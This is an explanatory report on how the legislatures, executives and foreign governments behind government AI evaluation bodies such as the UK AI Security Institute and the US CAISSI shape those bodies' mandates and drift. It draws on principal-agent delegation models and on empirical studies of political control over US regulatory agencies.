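# How several principals shape the mandates and drift of government AI evaluation bodies

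## Government AI evaluation bodies and the authorities they answer to

A government AI evaluation body tests advanced AI models for capabilities and risks. Governments call these bodies safety institutes, security institutes, centers or offices. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The European Union has its AI Office, and Japan, South Korea and France have bodies of their own. The oldest date from November 2023.

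Every government AI evaluation body answers to more than one authority. A president or minister gives it instructions, a legislature approves its budget and asks questions, other departments want a say in what it tests, and foreign governments can make its work easier or harder. These authorities often want different things. Which of them the body follows depends partly on how its founders set it up and partly on which powers each authority holds at the time.

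### What an evaluation body does

Evaluation bodies in the US and the UK get access to models through voluntary testing agreements, contracts under which a developer provides a model without any legal duty to do so. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (CAISI was the center's previous name). Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses a question about nerve agents, evaluators learn little about what it could supply to a user who got past the refusal.

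Then come the tests. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, sort them into four kinds:

- Automated capability assessments run a model through a large set of tasks.
- In red-teaming, experts attack the model to make it produce harmful output.
- Human uplift evaluations measure how much better people do at a task, including a dangerous one, with the model's help.
- Agent evaluations give the model some autonomy and watch what it does over many steps.

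Tests of AI agents are the least settled. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent booking a flight, where a tester who checks only whether the booking went through will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Kore and Dhawan note that the UK institute does not aim to declare any system safe, even one that tests well. They also cite an objection from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, that developers can train a model on the test questions. The researchers add that a small change to a product can alter its behavior, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

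In most countries, the evaluation body can only report its findings. The main exception is the EU AI Office, which also enforces law. The UK institute neither approves nor bans models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how it shares its findings with developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards before release. In the US, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* discusses that order alongside a November 2026 bill that would make reviews mandatory. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to open their models to the National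 Security Agency, so mandatory testing would not necessarily strengthen CAISSI.

Government AI evaluation bodies mainly produce information, so an authority can steer them without changing their legal powers. It can influence which models and risks the staff examine, or decide who sees the results.

### Principals, agents and mandates

Political scientists describe these relationships in terms borrowed from economics. Car safety is an everyday example. The US Congress wanted safer cars but had neither the crash halls nor the engineers, so it passed a law and delegated the job to an agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Congress is the principal, an authority that has delegated a task to a body and can instruct, fund, staff, reward or punish it. The agency is the agent, the body that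 carries out the task. Its mandate consists of the tasks, powers and limits that a law, order, decision or ministerial statement gives it.

The agency soon knows far more about crashes than Congress does, and formal models of delegation build on this weakness in the arrangement. Principals protect themselves with two kinds of control. An ex ante control is a limit written into the agent's design before it acts, such as a duty to report or an expiry date. An ex post control is a reaction after the agent acts, such as a hearing, a budget cut or a dismissal.

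The car agency's principals include the president as well as Congress, because the president nominates its head and can give it orders. Authorities that each control an agent separately are called multiple principals, and they can give it contradictory instructions. A collective principal is a group of actors, such as a council of EU member states, who must agree among themselves before instructing the agent as one. If they fail to agree, the agent gets no instruction, and the deadlock can leave it considerable discretion. Real cases mix the two types. Congress is a collective principal internally, because both chambers must agree to pass a law, but for the agency it is one of multiple principals, alongside the president.

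An evaluation body's principals are those who delegate authority to it, not everyone who influences it. Developers decide whether the UK institute gets a model, but they have delegated nothing to it. Nor has the US government, which reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If those reports are right, a foreign government nearly stopped part of the institute's work without holding any formal power over it.

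### Three kinds of drift

Critics of an evaluation body often say that it has drifted from its purpose. The word covers at least three different things.

Bureaucratic drift means that the agent's work departs from what its creators wanted through the agent's own choices. Staff might, for example, prefer publishable research to the routine checks that the founding minister asked for. Coalitional drift means that the mandate, or the use made of it, changes because new office-holders want something different from those who created the body. Drift toward one principal means that the body's work comes to follow one principal's preferences at the expense of the others'. (A further term, forum drift, describes a failure on the other side of the relationship: an overseer does not use the oversight powers it has.)

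People often confuse the first two. When a body obeys a new minister, its principal has changed, but the body has not drifted. Someone who liked the old priorities may have good reason to complain about the minister, or about the founders who left the mandate so easy to change, but supervising the staff more tightly would not help. Coalitional drift can also begin without anyone inside the agency doing anything. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and will take over the committees in January 2027. CAISSI will then face overseers with a different agenda, even if its staff carry on as before.

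The agent's behavior alone is usually not enough to tell the kinds of drift apart. Suppose an evaluation body stops publishing its results, as the US center did in 2026. If the staff chose this against the wishes of everyone above them, it is bureaucratic drift. If a new minister ordered it and the legislature has no objection, it is coalitional drift. If the executive wants silence while the legislature wants the reports, the body is drifting toward one principal. This can overlap with coalitional drift, since a change of minister may have caused it. Telling the kinds apart requires knowing who wanted what, and when. That is harder for bodies that began with a press announcement than for those that began with a statute, because an announcement records little of what the body's creators intended.

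### The bodies and their overseers

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the standard early description. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because all were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. These institutes focused on evaluations, which supported research, standards and international cooperation. The EU AI Office started at about the same time, but the paper treated it separately because its mandate was much broader and stronger. Araujo and colleagues thought France, with its emphasis on innovation, might lead a second wave. They also reported criticisms that the institutes specialized too narrowly, duplicated the work of existing standards bodies and were close enough to industry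 to put their impartiality at risk.

This history is still largely accurate, with the large exception of the safety mandate. The American and British bodies still have no regulatory powers, but the mandate has proved much less durable, and both governments have since removed "safety" from the bodies' names.

Araujo and colleagues compared the bodies by activity, funding and institutional model. The table below compares them by who holds power over them.

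| Body | Founding instrument | Host | Who appoints the head | Who funds it | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | Government announcement, 2023; tasks set by the commerce secretary's statement | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department; acting head in late 2026 | Congress, by yearly appropriation | Congress |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Prime minister's announcement, 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Unclear; the Cabinet Office announces senior appointments | Government budget, with Parliament's approval | UK Parliament |
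| EU: AI Office | Commission decision, 2024; further tasks under the AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | EU budget | European Parliament |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Government, through the host; amount unclear | National Diet |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Government launch, 2024; AI Basic Act since 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unclear | Ministry of Science and ICT | National Assembly |
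| France: INESIA | Government announcement, 2025 | No separate legal body; the prime minister's defense and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it | Unclear | Unclear | National Assembly and Senate |

The American and British rows are current as of autumn 2026. The other four mostly reflect the arrangements at founding, so a host or an appointment may have changed since. Such changes can happen quickly. On July 22, 2026, the British government announced the institute's move to the center of government in one sentence of a fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Even recent documents can omit basic facts. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) includes tributes from the prime minister and the AI minister but does not show whether either of them made the appointment.

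### Five indicators

A table of formal powers says little about which of them get used. Five indicators make the cases comparable on that point.

1. Who can rewrite the mandate alone? In the US the commerce secretary has done it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* contains a list of six tasks, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that list almost word for word under the newer name. Had Congress written the tasks into a statute, the secretary would have needed its consent to change them.

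2. Who appoints and removes the head? Removal is probably the more revealing half, because it can happen quickly and without a vote. In April 2026 the US center's director lost the post within days of getting it, as the Associated Press reported.

3. Who sets the budget? The authority that proposes a figure and the one that votes on it may differ. The US center received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is nearer $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The UK institute has about £66 million a year by the count in Mint's *AI oversight*, and in October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

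4. Who receives the results, and who releases them? These are separate powers. Experts from across the US government can take part in CAISSI's evaluations, some of which may take place in classified settings, so a finding can circulate widely among officials and never reach the public or Congress.

5. Whose priorities does the testing follow? The evidence here is the choice of risks and models, including what the body has stopped looking at. The US task list covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also the capabilities and possible backdoors of "adversary" systems. In Britain, bias and freedom of speech fell outside the institute's remit in February 2025, as Kore and Dhawan recount.

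Each indicator should be checked against both formal arrangements and informal practice. CAISSI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which an organization chart would not show.

The fifth indicator is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tests that match a minister's wishes do not prove that the minister controls the body, because the staff may have wanted to run the same tests anyway, and quite possibly did for cyber and biological risks. The informative cases are those where two principals wanted incompatible things and the body had to choose between them.

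## What delegation theory predicts for an agency with several principals

An agency whose principals want incompatible things must disappoint at least one of them. Which one depends largely on who can punish the agency, how difficult that would be, and whose consent they would need. Since the 1980s, political scientists and economists have used small mathematical models to study these conflicts. The models leave out nearly everything about real agencies, but they help identify which features of an agency's position ought to matter.

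An imaginary evaluation body can illustrate most of these predictions. Its principals disagree only about what percentage of testing should go to national-security misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The legislature wants 30 percent and the president wants 70 percent. Given two other options, each prefers whichever is closer to its own target.

### Why principals write controls in advance

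Legislators can try to control an agency by monitoring it and punishing it when it strays. Monitoring takes a lot of time and effort, but they can leave much of it to the groups that benefit from a law, who will complain if the agency lets them down. Political scientists call this fire-alarm oversight. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast pointed out that these complaints help only if the politicians who hear them can correct the problem, and often they can't, even when they know precisely what the agency did.

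Suppose the imaginary body spends nothing on national-security misuse, and the legislature and the president agree on a law that sets the share at 50. The legislature wants 30, so it accepts 50, which is 20 points away, over 0, which is 30 points away. The staff then deliver only 20, and the president asks for a second law to enforce the first. But 20 is only 10 points from what the legislature wants, so it will now refuse anything above 40. The second law will therefore set the share between 30 and 40, below the original 50, even though neither side has changed its mind.

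If the staff had delivered 45 instead, there would be no second law at all. Any move up from 45 hurts the legislature and any move down hurts the president, and each can block a bill. McCubbins and colleagues draw this as a triangle with the House, the Senate and the president at its corners. An agency that stays inside the triangle is safe from correction by law. (They derive the result for a game played once, and they acknowledge that a long relationship allows more complicated patterns.)

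The article's example is air pollution. In the 1970s, American courts read the clean air law as requiring the government to prevent significant deterioration of air quality. According to the article, the coalition behind the 1970 law had not foreseen this and could not restore its original policy, given what the House, the Senate and the president each preferred by then. Congress could still change procedure, and in 1977 it required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a more elaborate written record and state the bases for its decisions more clearly.

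Legislators therefore have reason to use ex ante controls, which they set before the agency acts. If they know what outcome they want, they can write it into the law. More often the right answer depends on technical facts that nobody has yet, but legislators can still decide whose information counts. They can fund the agency's own research so that it depends less on well-organized lobbies. They can also choose who bears the burden of proof. A rule that makers must prove a drug safe before selling it favors different people from a rule that the government must prove a chemical dangerous before banning it. Legislators can also slow the agency down by requiring it to announce a plan, collect comments and publish reasons. The agency then can't surprise them with a finished policy, and opponents have time to act while the old policy is still in force.

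In a 1987 article, the same three scholars argued that procedures keep an agency faithful to the coalition that created it, even when no one in the coalition is watching. The later article adds that the coalition's members distrust one another. After they strike a deal, each has a reason to press the agency for better terms, and all of them would waste effort doing so. They may therefore prefer to limit everyone's influence over the agency, including their own. Congress gains more from this than the president, who can dismiss agency heads and issue orders without anyone's approval.

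All of this protects the founders against the agency. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a commentary on the 1989 article, and Shepsle again in 1992, pointed out a second danger, the founders' own successors. Protecting against one danger can expose the founders to the other. If the founders have settled on 50 and make the body responsive to whoever holds office, it delivers 50 while they are in power, but moves 30 points away if successors who want 80 take over. If they instead insulate the body, with a fixed term for its head and an income that doesn't depend on a yearly vote, the staff, who privately prefer 45, drift to 45 and stay there under any government.

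Insulation takes 5 points from these founders for certain and saves them 30 if they lose power, so it is worthwhile when the chance of losing power is above one in six. Real founders have no such figures, but politicians who expect to lose the next election should still want a body that is hard to control, and those who feel secure should want one that is easy to control. A detailed statute is a partial exception, since it binds both the staff and later ministers until a new law replaces it. However, its details will go out of date, and this happens quickly in AI testing.

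### Who can redirect the agency, and at what cost

In the discussion so far, only a new law could correct the agency. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, built a model in which the president and Congress hold different powers over the same agency. They concluded that the president, the House and the Senate control the bureaucracy collectively, so no one of them can be singled out as the controller.

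These models are called spatial because they treat policies as points and disagreement as distance. In them, the agency works out which figures its principals would leave in place, then picks the one it likes best. If the imaginary body prefers 45 and only a new law can correct it, its principals would leave any figure from 30 to 70 in place, so it stays at 45.

Suppose the president can redirect the body alone, by giving an order or replacing its head. Doing so usually causes the president some political damage, perhaps through a public row or a wave of resignations. If that damage equals 10 points on the same scale as the policy positions, the president acts only when the body is more than 10 points away from 70, so the body moves to 60. If acting does the president no damage, the body has to move to 70 to avoid interference. Legal protection from dismissal gives the body more freedom by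 increasing the damage. If the damage rises to 30, the body can return to 45, because the president would gain only 25 points by moving it to 70. Any damage of 25 or more has this effect, so protection beyond that point makes no difference to this particular body.

| Who can correct the body | Legislature | President | Figures safe from correction | Choice of a body that wants 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
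| Only a new law | 30 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 45 |
| Also the president alone, at a cost of 10 | 30 | 70 | 60 to 70 | 60 |
| Also the president alone, at no cost | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Also the president alone, at a cost of 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 to 70 | 45 |
| Only a new law | 80 | 70 | 70 to 80 | 70 |

In the last row, an election has moved the legislature's preferred share from 30 to 80, so the body's 45 is now below what either principal wants. The legislature could pass a bill for 80 and the president would sign it, because 80 is 10 points from the president's preferred 70 and 45 is 25 points away. Moving to 65 would not be enough, because the president would still sign a bill for anything up to 75. Any figure below 70 leaves room for a law that sets the share at 70 or higher, so the body does best by moving to 70 itself. Protecting its head from dismissal would not change this.

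The body now does exactly what the president wants because the legislature moved, while the president's wishes and powers stayed the same. An outsider might well conclude, wrongly, that the president had taken control of the body. If the legislature had moved from 30 to 10 instead, the body would have stayed at 45. In the model, replacing the majority with one that disagrees more with the president does not by itself change what the body does.

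That conclusion needs a qualification where the legislature votes on the budget every year, because it can refuse money without the president's consent, which it needs to pass a law. The legislature can then punish the body alone, though a cut also hurts the testing it wants. To avoid punishment, the body needs a figure close enough to 70 for the president and close enough to 30 for the legislature. If punishing the body means a loss of 15 for the president and 30 for the legislature, the safe figures run from 55 to 60. If the two losses add up to less than 40, the distance between the principals, no safe figure exists and the body has to choose which punishment to take.

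Two assumptions in the example probably misstate the agency's strength. The first is that passing a law takes no effort. A real bill competes for time with everything else on the agenda, which gives agencies more room to act. Agencies may even help to create that room. Napolio (2025), in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action*, argues from data on dozens of American agencies that they make policy jointly with other agencies when doing so adds blocking points in Congress. The second assumption is that everybody knows the current share, but a president who has never heard of the body won't redirect it, however easy the formal steps are.

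An executive veto over the agency can sometimes help the legislature. The veto hurts the legislature in the table because the legislature and the executive disagree about a single number. *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* models a legislature and an executive whose voters may care about different policies. An agency that expects an executive review designs its proposal to blunt that review, and the proposal can suit the legislature better than what the agency would have done unsupervised. This may explain why legislatures delegate work to agencies that a hostile president can overrule.

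The president's cost column matters most for evaluation bodies because, on paper, the executive can redirect them with little difficulty. The commerce secretary set the US center's tasks by a statement, and the British institute also began without a statute. The spatial model therefore puts both bodies close to the executive's preferred figure.

### Rewards from several principals at once

In spatial models, the agency can deliver any figure it chooses. Economists have worried more about how much effort the agent makes. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyzes the general case of one agent whom several principals try to influence separately, each with its own rewards and penalties. It treats separately the case of outsiders, such as campaign donors, who have no constitutionally guaranteed power to impose incentives and must bargain with the agent instead. AI developers are in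 roughly that position with an evaluation body.

Avinash Dixit, an economist at Princeton, used a model of this kind in 1996 to explain why public agencies so rarely offer strong financial rewards. In a simplified version, an agent works on a task, and everyone sees the output, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Each extra unit of output is worth 1 to the principals together. They pass a fraction of this on to the agent, which could be money, a bigger budget or praise. A larger fraction draws out more effort, but it also makes the agent's reward depend more on luck, and a cautious agent needs compensation for that.

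Call the total fraction B, and let k measure how much the risk matters. (Formally, k is the agent's dislike of risk, multiplied by the variance of the luck and by the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly.) A single principal raises the reward until the remaining gain from one more unit of output, 1 − B, equals the extra cost of risk, kB. Solving 1 − B = kB gives

B = 1/(1 + k).

Suppose next that n principals each set a reward without consulting the others. Each compares its own remaining gain with the extra cost of risk. That cost is still the full kB, because the agent's exposure depends on the total reward and not on who pays it. Adding up the n conditions gives 1 − B = nkB, and so

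B = 1/(1 + nk).

Together, the principals count the same risk n times. With k = 1, one principal passes on half of the gain, while three pass on a quarter in total, or one-twelfth each if their stakes are equal. In this version, effort falls in proportion to the reward, so it also halves. The proportional loss grows with k. At k = 4, one principal offers a fifth and three together offer a thirteenth. If luck plays no part, k is zero and three principals do as well as one.

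In Dixit's fuller model, the principals no longer want the same thing but care about different tasks. For example, a minister might want classified cyber tests while a parliamentary committee wants published research. Each rewards the agency for its preferred task and is willing to shield the agency from the consequences of neglecting the other. The rewards partly cancel out, so staff face little consequence for missing either target.

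An agency with many principals can still be active under this theory. Weak rewards leave more room for the staff's other motives, which in a technical body may be professional pride or the wish to publish. If those motives match what the founders wanted, the loss from weak rewards may be small. Theorists have also found cases in which two strongly biased principals do better than one, because their biases offset each other.

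The damage also depends on what the principals can see. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, in *Common Agency and Coordination*, proved that separate principals with complete information can still steer an agent to an efficient action. Having several principals does harm in combination with poor information, which is likely in the case of an evaluation body. Overseers can easily count completed tests, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the tests checked for the right thing, so k is probably large.

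### Oversight that each principal leaves to the others

If information is the remedy, someone has to gather it. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) asked who would do so when two legislative committees oversee the same agency. Gailmard assumed that both committees value the agency's project in order to examine whether having two principals is enough to cause a loss of control, even without conflict between them.

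Everyone can see what the agency's project costs, but only the agency knows how much of a high cost is due to the project's difficulty and how much to its own lack of effort to save money. It can therefore blame difficulty for slack. A single uninformed principal tolerates some slack because eliminating it would require excessive rewards. With two uninformed principals, the term that lowers effort appears twice in the equations, so the agency works even less hard. If both principals know how difficult the project is, the agency works as hard for them as it would for one informed principal.

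Before setting its rewards, each committee can buy an audit that may reveal the truth. Whatever one committee learns, the other learns too, since hearings are public and staff talk. Suppose a fully reliable audit is worth 6 to each committee, and the committee that runs it gains another 1 in publicity. Either committee would then pay up to 7, and the audit is worth 13 to the two together. If it costs 10, it is worth buying jointly, but neither committee will buy it alone.

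If an audit cost 5, one of the principals would carry it out anyway, and if it cost 20, it would not be worth doing. Oversight falls short only when the cost is in the middle range. Gailmard uses this result to reconcile scholars who accuse Congress of neglecting oversight with those who think it does about the right amount.

A better audit method can leave committees worse off and less likely to learn the truth. Suppose that knowing the truth is worth 200 to each of two committees, and that an audit costs 49 and succeeds half the time. A second audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 50 to 75 percent. That increase is worth 50 to the committee that pays for it, slightly more than the cost, so both committees audit. If the method improves so that it succeeds 60 percent of the time, a second audit would raise the chance from 60 to 84 percent. That increase is worth 48, less than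 the cost, so only one committee audits. The chance of learning the truth drops from 75 to 60 percent, and the committees' joint gain after costs drops from 202 to 191.

In *Decentralized legislative oversight of bureaucratic policy making*, King, Gailmard and Wood (2023) found that committees with similar interests try to free-ride on one another, as in the earlier model, while committees with competing interests engage in "dueling oversight", in which they oversee too much and have little overall effect on the agency. The number of hearings is therefore a poor measure of control. Committees may leave an agency unquestioned because they are satisfied with it or because each is leaving the work to the others, and monthly hearings may come from competing committees whose efforts cancel out.

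### When the principals must act as one

In the last two models, each principal acts alone. Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney (2003) studied delegation to international organizations, which is also the subject of a volume they edited with Darren Hawkins and David Lake (2006). The member states of these organizations usually act together as a collective principal. The distinction between multiple and collective principals matters most when the number of principals changes.

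When all members of a collective principal must agree, adding a member either gives the agent more room or leaves its room unchanged. If the legislature at 30 and the president at 70 must agree on every instruction, the agent can safely choose any position from 30 to 70. Adding a third member at 10 widens the safe range to 10 to 70, while adding one at 50 doesn't change it. Adding a separate principal who can punish the agent without the others' agreement usually shrinks the safe range, because the agent must also stay close to that principal's position.

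The voting rule affects an agent's freedom as much as the number of principals does. Suppose the five states on a council want the agent to set a figure at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 respectively. If the council decides unanimously, the agent can settle anywhere from 20 to 80. If four votes suffice, the four states that want 35 or more would vote to raise any figure below 35, and the four that want 65 or less would vote to lower any figure above 65, so the agent's range narrows to between 35 and 65. Under simple majority rule, the agent can settle only on 50, the figure the middle state wants. Disagreement among member states therefore doesn't fully explain an agent's freedom unless we also know how many votes an instruction needs.

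A collective principal spares the agent contradictory orders, and its slowness protects an old mandate. When one of several ministers changes, the others can refuse to go along, so coalitional drift happens only if enough of them change their minds to pass a new instruction. The same slowness makes it harder to correct staff who drift on their own. This is again the founders' trade-off from Horn and Shepsle, and here the voting rule insulates the agency.

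A council may be formally collective even though one member provides most of the agent's funding or lends most of its staff. That member can punish the agent without a vote, so the agent will probably treat it as a separate principal.

### What changes when the product is information

The models above concern decisions, such as how strict a pollution rule should be or what a project may cost, but an evaluation body mainly supplies information. Its principals can fight over which tests it runs and who sees the results. The theory fits disputes over tests better than disputes over access to results.

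The choice of what to test works much like the line from 0 to 100. The body picks a mix of tests, each principal has a favorite mix, and anyone who learns the mix can object to it. But where testing is voluntary, developers can block some points on the line without being principals. A legislature and a president who agree on 70 still won't get it if developers refuse to hand over the models that the tests require. A body that has hired microbiologists will also need time to become a cybersecurity laboratory, so its work may change a year or more after its instructions do. A short delay is therefore weak evidence of resistance.

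The circulation of results differs from the spatial model, in which a legislature reacts to a figure it can see. A legislature that never hears of a finding can't react to it, and may not know that a report exists. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from affected parties, fails for the same reason. The people whom the testing is supposed to protect can't complain about an unpublished result. Developers usually can, since the evaluation bodies tend to share findings with them, so any complaints are likely to come from industry.

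Publication is also irreversible, unlike a pollution rule, which a later government can relax. A principal that wants secrecy therefore has to act before publication, through a rule of prior approval or the fear of dismissal. A principal that wants disclosure can demand the report later, provided it knows the report exists. This gives an advantage to whichever principal works most closely with the body day to day, normally the executive.

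Gailmard's assumption that whatever one overseer learns will reach the others may also fail. If the results are classified, a committee can't free-ride on facts it isn't allowed to see, but secrecy mostly makes oversight more expensive. Two committees that could have shared the findings of one audit costing 5 must each pay 5 for the same facts. Secrecy also removes the publicity that made auditing attractive.

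Finally, an evaluation body can avoid learning something unwelcome. The spatial model leaves out this possibility because its agency already has the information it needs and only picks a figure. Testers who expect a minister to resent a result can skip the test or run a shallow version of it. Tight control can thus deprive the principal of the reliable information it wanted from the agent. Some principals may not mind. A government courting AI companies might prefer not to have a finding that it would then have to act on.

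Conflict between principals can also be easier to resolve when it involves two issues instead of one. If the president cares mainly about what the body tests and the legislature mainly about receiving reports, the body can give each what it values most. In a model with only one policy dimension, this would look like obedience to the president.

### Predictions for the cases

Delegation theory is loose enough to explain almost anything after the fact, so the predictions below are ones that the history of the evaluation bodies could contradict.

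1. A body's work will follow the principal who can redirect it alone and cheaply. Where a minister can rewrite the tasks or replace the head without anyone's consent, the choice of tests should move toward a new minister's priorities, allowing for the time it takes to hire. Fixed terms and statutory tasks should slow this down. A body with no such protection that kept up work its minister openly opposed would count against the prediction.

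2. A change in the legislature will move the body only if the legislature can act on its new preferences, either through a law that the executive accepts or through the budget. Otherwise there should be letters and hearings, and the testing should stay much the same. The prediction fails if a body shifts toward a legislature that has neither the votes for a law nor a credible threat to cut funds.

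3. Disclosure will change sooner than testing. An executive that wants something different from its predecessor can stop publication at once, and other principals will be slow to notice. The opposite order, with new test priorities while unwelcome reports continue to appear, would suggest that the body has more independence than its formal position implies.

4. Committees that broadly agree about a body will oversee it too little, each relying on the others, and hostile committees will oversee it a great deal with little effect. Here the awkward case would be a group of like-minded committees that share the work and press the body until it changes course.

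5. Bodies that answer to a collective principal will have mandates that change slowly and staff with more discretion. A body that several ministries must instruct jointly should keep its original tasks through a change of one minister, whereas a body under a single minister may not. If a shared body turns as quickly as the others, either the ministries all changed their minds together or one of them was in charge all along.

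## What studies of other agencies have found

Researchers need long records of agency actions to test these predictions, so most of the evidence comes from American regulators, whose inspections and fines are easy to count. AI evaluation bodies have no comparable record, so these studies are a better guide to which powers help a principal influence an agency than to how much an evaluation body would change in response.

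### Agency output after political events

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, followed the output of seven American agencies through the end of the Carter presidency and the start of Reagan's. They estimated how each agency's output normally varied, then looked for a departure from that pattern after a dated event, such as the arrival of a new head or a budget cut.

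Wood and Waterman found that all seven agencies they studied responded to political tools. Appointments mattered most, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganizations. This fits the prediction that a body follows whoever can easily redirect it, although Wood and Waterman describe appointment as a power that the president shares with Congress. Where a department picks the head itself, as with the US AI center, the legislature has no part in the appointment.

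The study covers a single change of president, between two presidents with very different views of regulation. Appointments may matter less when the new president broadly agrees with the old one. Counting output also misses changes in quality, since an agency can maintain its number of inspections by choosing easier targets.

In an earlier study, *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, Wood (1988) examined how vigorously the Environmental Protection Agency enforced air pollution rules between 1977 and 1985. The study found that elected politicians had limited influence when the agency had substantial resources and was eager to use them. The two results are compatible, because an agency can respond to a new head and still end up far from what the president wanted. But a small evaluation body probably has more eagerness than resources.

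The order of events matters too. Andrew Whitford's 2005 article on political control by multiple principals looks at a president and a Congress that influence an agency in turn. Suppose an agency carries out 100 inspections a month, a new head appointed by the president cuts them to 80, and pressure from Congress brings them back to 100 a year later. Someone who compares only the first and last figures will conclude that neither principal had any influence, when both did.

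Wood and Waterman considered it established that elected institutions can control agencies, and they wanted researchers to study what helps or limits that control. Little progress followed, according to *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, which uses data on more than 1,000 public organizations. This is probably because such a study must measure expertise, outside support, budget autonomy and much else across many organizations.

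American states offer another way to get enough cases. Bergquist's *Controlling the Regulators* examines the environmental enforcement actions that state agencies reported between 2000 and 2017. It compares states where Republicans narrowly won control with states where they narrowly lost, on the assumption that close races are partly a matter of luck. This makes it easier to separate the effect of party control from other differences between Republican and Democratic states. Bergquist found that governors and legislatures both influence enforcement, through different channels, though the estimates strictly apply to states with close elections.

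An appointment can also change who is willing to work with an agency. Krause and Lewis (2024) describe how this happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after President Trump made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, its acting head in November 2017. Mulvaney had wanted to abolish the bureau when he was in Congress, and as its head he read its legal powers narrowly and tried to restrain its enforcement. Consumer groups that had supported the bureau became critics and refused to help him. Losing outside partners could do more harm to a body that relies on voluntary testing agreements, because it may also lose access to the models it is supposed to test.

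### More committees, less influence for Congress

Output counts can't measure influence that leaves no record. For example, an agency that expects trouble from a committee may change its plans before anyone holds a hearing. Hearings may even be most common where Congress has failed to get its way. For *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) therefore asked the people who run federal programs about influence on their agencies.

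The researchers approached 6,690 executives and program managers and received at least partial answers from 2,225 of them, in 128 agencies and bureaus. The survey covered 2007 and 2008, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president. Respondents rated how much influence the White House, congressional committees and other groups had over policy decisions in their agency. The researchers subtracted each person's rating for the committees from their rating for the White House, which gave a scale from −4 (Congress dominates completely) to +4 (the White House dominates completely). Respondents also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from zero, one or two, three or four, and so on up to nine or more.

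The president had more influence relative to Congress where more committees were involved. An increase of one step, from one or two committees to three or four, was associated with a rise of 0.22 on the influence scale, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between no committees and nine or more was equivalent to Congress dropping from "a good bit" of influence to "some" while the president stayed at "a good bit".

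The estimate is fairly imprecise. Its standard error is 0.11, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.44. When Clinton and colleagues compared executives within the same agency, one step on the committee scale went with a difference of only 0.07 to 0.09. The relationship is still there, but differences between agencies that the researchers couldn't measure may explain part of the larger figure. (Individual answers are also noisier than agency averages, which would shrink the estimate.)

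An agency's legal form was associated with a larger difference. Other things equal, independent commissions were 0.78 points closer to the congressional end of the scale, about as large a difference as three and a half steps on the committee scale. A legislature that wants influence might therefore do better to change an agency's legal form than to add another committee.

The researchers checked whether they had cause and effect backwards, with more committees getting involved after a president has already taken control. They did not find more committees at work where executives reported growing White House involvement. House and Senate rules also fix committee jurisdictions in the short term.

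It is less clear why additional committees weaken Congress. The committees may disagree about what the agency should do, or agree but leave the work to one another, as in Gailmard's model. To separate these explanations, Clinton and colleagues placed agency staff and members of Congress on one ideological scale, using executives' views on 14 issues Congress had voted on. Of the 30 agencies with enough respondents, 25 had at least one committee on each side of them. The spread of opinion among committees made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of committees. This tends to support free-riding and the effort of coordination as explanations, but the researchers call the result speculative.

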